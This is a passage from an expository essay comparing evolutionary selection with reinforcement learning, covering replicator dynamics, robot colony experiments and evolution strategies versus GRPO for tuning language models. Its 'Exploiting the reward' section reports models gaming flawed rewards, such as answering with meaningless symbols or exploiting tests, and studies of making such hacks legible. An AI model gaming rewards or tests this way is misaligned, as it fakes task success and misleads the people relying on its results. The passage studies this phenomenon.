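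Selection uses a program's total score without crediting individual actions, which is a disadvantage when actions have immediate effects but can help when the effects are delayed. Salimans and colleagues show that the random error in a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions in an episode, while the error in the evolution-strategies estimate does not depend on that number. Discounting distant rewards reduces the error in the policy gradient, but it biases the estimate if actions have lasting effects. With a discount of 1% per step, a reward that arrives 200 steps later counts for 13% of its value.

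Scoring a whole life can also reward a relationship between two behaviours. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train a model on both its answer to a question and its report of whether it knows the answer. The paper contrasts reinforcing a single action with evaluating whole "patterns of life".

### 12,000 control steps and one decision

In the 2007 experiment with blue-light robots, selection used very little of the information from each robot's lifetime. Each robot had ten trials of 1,200 control steps and could gain or lose a point at every step. After all 12,000 steps, the software added up the points and used the total only to determine whether the robot was in the best 20%.

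A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When the odds are 20 to 80, the answer carries

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

This is an upper limit on what selection could use from each robot's life. When Floreano and colleagues selected whole colonies, each decision covered ten robots, which reduced the limit to 0.072 bits per robot. Luck reduces it further, since a robot with a good genome can still do badly in its trials.

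A reinforcement learner in the same arena could use the rewards from all 12,000 steps. If the robot were equally likely to gain a point, lose one or do neither at each step, independently of the other steps, the rewards would carry about 19,000 bits of information. The true figure would be far lower, because a robot at food now will probably still be there 50 milliseconds later. But the learner could still use the timing of the rewards to find that driving onto the grey paper earned points, whereas selection can only keep genomes that happened to produce such driving.

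Selection makes up for this by acting on many robots over many generations. With 1,000 robots in each population and 500 generations, the decisions could carry about 360,000 bits in total, for a genome of only 240 bits. Most of that capacity is wasted because each decision applies to a robot's whole genome at once, so harmful mutations can survive alongside useful ones.

### A learning rule that follows the replicator equation

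Despite these differences, one simple form of reinforcement learning obeys the same equation as selection in a large population. The rule, known as Cross learning, applies to an agent that chooses among a fixed list of actions with certain probabilities. Whenever the agent takes an action, it raises the probability of repeating it, by more if the payoff was high. If the agent takes action i and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, then

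new xᵢ = xᵢ + αu(1 − xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the probability of action i and α is the step size. The agent multiplies the probabilities of its other actions by 1 − αu, so that the total stays at one.

Take the single-round prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs divided by 5. Suppose both players cooperate half the time and α is 0.1. These four outcomes are equally likely:

| Own move | Other's move | Payoff | Change in probability of cooperating |
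|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.6 | +0.030 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | −0.050 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.2 | −0.010 |

The average change is −0.0075. In general, it is αxᵢ(fᵢ − φ), where fᵢ is the average payoff of action i and φ is the agent's average payoff over all its actions. Here that gives 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.0075. Apart from the step size α, this is the replicator equation, but x now stands for one agent's probability of choosing an action rather than a strategy's share of a population.

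*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) shows when this correspondence holds. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), its theorem states that as the step size shrinks towards zero, with time rescaled to match, the learning process converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite period. With tiny steps, the agent's probabilities hardly change while it samples many outcomes, so chance averages out as it does in a very large population.

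In a game between two learners, each learner corresponds to a whole population whose members meet only members of the other population. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the result in this two-player form. The learners need not know that they are in a game. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* points out that the pair follow the dynamics of the game even though each learner has only a short-sighted model of its surroundings, based on its own rewards.

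Luck matters more when the learning steps are larger. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) shows that a learner that updates its probabilities after batches of five observations fluctuates randomly around the path predicted by the replicator equation, much as a small population drifts. A Cross learner can also get stuck, because every positive payoff makes the chosen action more likely, even if another action would have given a higher payoff. An early run of cooperation therefore reinforces itself. According to *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), a learner with two actions stops changing once the probability of either reaches 1. Similarly, a population without mutation cannot recover a strategy that has died out.

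Learning models have their own counterpart to mutation. If an agent gradually forgets past payoffs, the equation acquires an extra term:

dxᵢ/dt = βxᵢ(fᵢ − φ) − λxᵢ(log xᵢ − L)

β sets how strongly payoffs affect the agent, λ is the rate of forgetting, and L is the average of log x over the agent's actions, weighted by their probabilities. The extra term is positive for rare actions and so keeps them from disappearing. Deliberate exploration works in a similar way. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends the analysis to games in which actions change the situation as well as the payoffs. Its main result resembles Nowak's finding that a moderate mutation rate can increase cooperation.

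### Where the correspondence ends

Forgetting and exploration restore actions already on the agent's list. Mutation can produce programs that no one has listed, but only those that can arise from changes to existing genomes. Reinforcement learning on a neural network can also produce behaviour that nobody specified, but it uses rewards to determine the direction in which the connections change, whereas mutations do not depend on rewards. Neither procedure follows the simple replicator equation, which assumes a complete list of strategies from the start.

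Selection also differs from learning because populations are finite. A population of 20 cannot be 1% tit for tat, whereas a learner can cooperate with a probability of 1%. David Fogel and colleagues simulated a contest between aggressive and peaceful strategies and found that finite populations often ended up far from the mixture theory predicts. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014) reports that later researchers traced the discrepancy to the two selection methods used in those simulations. So the rule for choosing parents can affect the outcome even when the payoffs stay the same.

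Selection also depends on relative success. Suppose each of three programs earns 10 points, and a mutation makes one of them give up 1 point to lower each of the others' scores by 3. The scores become 9, 7 and 7. If copies are proportional to scores, the mutant's expected share of the next generation rises from 33% to 39%, so this spiteful behaviour spreads. A reinforcement learner that tries the same thing earns 9 points instead of 10 and becomes less likely to repeat it.

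In a large population where everyone competes with everyone else, harming a few rivals makes almost no difference to a program's share. Spite therefore matters mainly when competition is local or the population is small. Researchers can also give a learner an incentive to harm its rivals by rewarding it for outscoring them. When the replicator equation describes a single learner, the average payoff it subtracts is the average across the learner's own possible actions, not the average payoff of its rivals.

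### What corresponds to relatedness

In the robot experiments on altruism, clones shared food because the benefit went to copies of the same genome. Engineers often let agents trained together by reinforcement learning share one set of weights, but having identical control programs does not by itself make the agents altruistic.

Suppose two agents share a network that cooperates with probability x. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point, and its partner gains 3. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies the term for each action by the reward of the agent that took it. That reward is 1 point lower when the agent cooperates, so training reduces x. The partner's 3 extra points reinforce whatever the partner did. Both agents end up defecting, although each would earn 2 points more if both cooperated.

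Selection among pairs of clones instead favours cooperation, because when a genome cooperates more, both of its copies score higher. An evolution strategy also favours cooperation if each altered network controls both agents and is scored on their combined total. Whether the clones share a network matters less than whether the scoring counts how each copy's actions benefit the other.

Shared rewards have this effect directly. If each agent's reward is its own score plus a fraction w of its partner's, cooperation pays when

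wb > c

This is Hamilton's rule with w in place of r. With b = 3 and c = 1, any w above 1/3 is enough. However, an engineer sets w in the reward, whereas relatedness depends on which genomes meet. Full sharing, with w = 1, also resembles copying robots according to their team's total and has the same drawback, which is that agents get credit for points their team-mates earned.

### Fixed programs, learned skills and evolved rewards

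Reinforcement learning changes a program during training, but the program can stay fixed afterwards. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, note that most leading language models stay fixed after training. A fixed policy is a control program in the same sense as an evolved one. If reinforcement learning and selection both produced the table CDCD, the two fixed programs would play identically without learning from their opponents, and would differ only in how they were produced.

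Harper and colleagues' tournament suggests that a fixed program may lose something by not adapting during a match. A human-written program called Desired Belief Strategy, which analyses its opponent as it plays, came twelfth by median score in the standard tournament, behind eleven trained programs. When each move had a 5% chance of being reversed, it came first. But its designers had built it to cope with such errors, and two of the next programs had trained under the same conditions, so the result does not isolate the value of adapting.

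Some systems combine learning and selection. In Elfwing and Doya's simulations, robots learned three skills by reinforcement in every generation: collecting energy, waiting for a partner and mating. Five evolved connection strengths determined whether a robot used its foraging or its mating skills at a given moment. Robots reproduced by finding each other and exchanging genomes, without a fitness function. A mating was more likely to produce offspring if the robot had plenty of energy.

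A robot's main choice was what to do when it could see both an energy source and the back of another robot. "Foragers" went for the energy, while "trackers", if they had enough energy, followed the other robot and waited for it to turn around. After 1,000 generations, 33 of the 70 populations consisted mostly of foragers, 28 mostly of trackers, and nine contained a distinct mixture of types.

The researchers then took robots from one mixed population and tested them in fixed proportions, 100 times each. The two types had equal numbers of offspring when about 25% were foragers. Foragers did better when they were rare, because trackers waited for them, which made mating easy. Robots inherited the preference for foraging or tracking, but each one had to learn for itself how to drive up to a partner.

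Evolution had also shaped how the robots learned. Their genomes specified settings of the learning method, including extra rewards that guided learning before a robot had succeeded at anything. A 240-millisecond reduction in the average time to mate was associated with about one more offspring. Selection favoured rewards that led to useful habits, even though each robot's habits disappeared with it. Switching off learning, or letting copies of the same genome learn in different surroundings, could show how much of such a robot's behaviour is inherited.

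*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) also describes a mixed method, for language models. Many randomly altered copies of a model answer the same question, and the majority answer is treated as correct. A reinforcement-style update then makes the model more likely to produce the responses that agreed with that answer. The variation is in the weights, as in evolution, but the update rewards the text of each response.

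### Early comparisons on games

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived interest in evolution strategies by showing that the method could train networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. The method is easy to spread over many processors because each processor has to send the others only a single score, as long as they can all reproduce the random numbers it used. With 1,440 processors, the team trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes.

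On Atari games, an hour of evolution strategies used about as much computation as a day of A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and scored better on 23 games and worse on 28. Evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much game experience to match A3C on most games, but saved computation by avoiding backpropagation, which traces errors back through the network. Some simulated humanoids trained with evolution strategies walked sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with the policy-gradient method they used for comparison.

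Such and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm closer to those in the earlier experiments. It kept the best of 1,000 networks, each with more than four million connection strengths, and made randomly altered copies without crossover. They compared it with evolution strategies and two reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A3C, on 13 Atari games. A3C had the best score on four games, and the other three methods had the best score on three each. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one desktop computer, compared with about four days for A3C and seven to ten for DQN.

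This is weaker evidence for evolution than it looks. The genetic algorithm used a billion frames of play and DQN used 200 million, and A3C's scores came from different starting positions. Trying random networks beat DQN on three of the games and A3C on six. On two games, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score within one generation, before selection could have contributed much. Some of these games evidently had good strategies that were easy to find by chance.

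### Improvement without better offspring

Such and colleagues classify evolution strategies as a gradient-based method, because they estimate a direction of improvement and move a single parent along it. In a genetic algorithm, a good mutant survives and leaves copies. Modern evolution strategies discard all the altered copies after each step, and move the parent towards those that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. Selection has no equivalent of moving away from low scorers, since a program cannot leave fewer than zero copies.

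Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the difference in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They trained language models to solve small Sudoku puzzles and arithmetic problems, using 30 altered copies of the model at each step. Partway through training, every copy was worse than its parent, but the parent kept improving. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that random changes occasionally produce a better program.

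Suppose two copies of a network are changed by a large amount in opposite directions. Each loses 10 points because the change disrupts the network, but one direction also adds a point and the other subtracts one. The copies score 9 and 11 points below the parent, so comparing them shows which direction is better. If disruption grows with the square of the distance while the gain grows in proportion to it, a step one-twentieth as long in the better direction gains 0.05 points and loses only 0.025 to disruption.

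Smaller changes produced some offspring that were better than the parent, but training made less progress with them because the differences in score were too small relative to the noise. Moving the parent a normal-sized step towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked, but less well than averaging, which cancels many of the random changes unrelated to the task. Ordinary selection could not have made progress with the same offspring, because it has to keep a mutant as it is.

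Results from evolution strategies are therefore weak evidence of what blind mutation and selection could produce. A robot population that needed 15 particular genes for reciprocity could not average its failed mutants to take a small step in the right direction. Averaging would not have helped much anyway, because partial reciprocity lowered a robot's score.

### Tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned whole language models by making random changes to billions of parameters, an approach most researchers had assumed would be hopelessly inefficient. They used populations of only 30, where earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. The main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

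These studies usually compare evolution strategies with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to the same question from one model, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the words of the better answers more likely. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, evolution strategies outperformed GRPO on all seven models, raising accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO.

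Abdi and colleagues repeated the comparison a few months later and found GRPO ahead on seven of eight combinations of model and task. Two of the models appear in both studies, with these accuracies on Countdown:

| Model | GRPO, 2025 | Evolution strategies, 2025 | GRPO, 2026 | Evolution strategies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 14.8% | 37.3% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 14.5% | 16.8% | 37.6% | 15.2% |

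The two studies disagree mostly because GRPO did far better in the second, on both models. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the software, settings or evaluation may explain this. The large advantage in the first study is therefore probably not a general property of the two methods. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found the two methods close in accuracy on a larger model. After 100 steps, evolution strategies had 75.1% accuracy on Countdown and GRPO had 74.5%.

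The methods differ more in how they change a model. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO. Most of this movement was a random walk in directions that hardly affected the reward. The squared distance grew in proportion to

α²dT/N

where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of steps and N the population size. This resembles neutral drift, and as with unconditional cooperation among tit-for-tat players, a change that is neutral now can matter later. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

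Abdi and colleagues also found that a model forgot earlier abilities when they kept training it with evolution strategies after it had stopped improving. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to overfitting on a small training set. In Ba and Zheng's own experiments, abilities outside the training task mostly survived, even though the weights moved over 40 times as far as under GRPO. They could also undo most of the small weight changes without losing the gains, which supports the idea that much of the movement was neutral.

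Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and tested how often a model found a correct answer in one try and in 32. These are averages over several tests:

| Model and method | One try | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), before tuning | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (1.5 billion), before tuning | 47.7% | 77.4% |
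| GRPO | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 49.9% | 78.9% |

GRPO improved the first guess more than evolution strategies did, but it tended to make the answers more alike, so further tries added less. Evolution strategies kept a wider range of solutions, but on one larger model they slightly lowered accuracy on a single try, from 60.1% to 59.6%. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Beyond the Best Guess* for models of up to 32 billion parameters, with evolution strategies usually ahead from about the second try onwards. Several of these researchers also worked on Qiu and colleagues' study. For the largest models, they compared their results with reinforcement learning models that other teams had trained.

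Evolution strategies save memory because they need no backpropagation, but a large population can require moving a lot of extra data. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) explains that giving each copy a full set of random changes means moving as many extra numbers through the processor as the model has weights. The method it analyses builds the changes from far fewer numbers, which makes very large populations practical. Smaller populations may sometimes be enough. In Ba and colleagues' tests, 16 copies did almost as well as 64 for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not for one of 0.5 billion.

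### Exploiting the reward

Qiu and colleagues also compared how the two methods respond to a flawed reward. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers, and rewarded it only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. With GRPO, the model sometimes answered with a few meaningless symbols of about the right length. A sufficiently strong penalty for departing from the original model prevented this. The model trained with evolution strategies never gave such answers, although it had no penalty and earned similar rewards.

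The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies improve the average score across many altered copies of a model. An exploit that works only with very precise weights scores badly on average, because most of the copies fail to carry it out. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reinforce a single lucky output. This is plausible, but the experiment covered one task and one model, with four runs per setting.

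The explanation also applies only to exploits that depend on precise settings. A sorting program that always returns an empty list, like the one GenProg evolved, does not, so averaging over similar programs would not remove it. Evolved programs have exploited so many tests that selection clearly offers no protection against exploits.

Reward hacking can still arise when a method changes a model's instructions instead of its weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, an evolutionary method, to optimize a model's prompt in settings with flawed rewards. The resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour while keeping its legitimate gains. This was possible because people can read a prompt, just as they can read a four-gene table, but they cannot easily find an exploit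 among billions of weights, whichever method put it there.

### Social dilemmas and deception

Direct comparisons of selection and reinforcement learning on social dilemmas or deception seem to be rare. The studies of language models use mathematics, general knowledge and short answers, while those from 2017 use video games and simulated bodies. No agent can gain at another's expense in these tasks. Research on Cross learners does cover social dilemmas, but it analyses only learning. A large population of these learners drifts towards defection in the prisoner's dilemma, as the replicator equation predicts for players without memory.

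The blue-light arena would suit a fair test of selection against reinforcement learning. Both methods could use the same 30-connection network and the same amount of robot time, with each robot's own points as the reward. Selection depends on how a robot scores relative to its competitors, but that would hardly separate the methods here, because only nine of a robot's 999 competitors for a place in the next generation were in its colony. Misleading those nine would help it mainly by leaving it more room at the food, and a reinforcement learner would earn the same extra points.

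The two methods could differ in whether they find the behaviour. Following the light brings food within seconds, so a reinforcement learner should learn to do it easily. Staying dark at the food helps only later, when competitors fail to arrive, and a learner that heavily discounts future rewards could miss that benefit. Selection gives the later points full weight, but it gives the same weight to points the robot gains by luck during its 12,000 steps.
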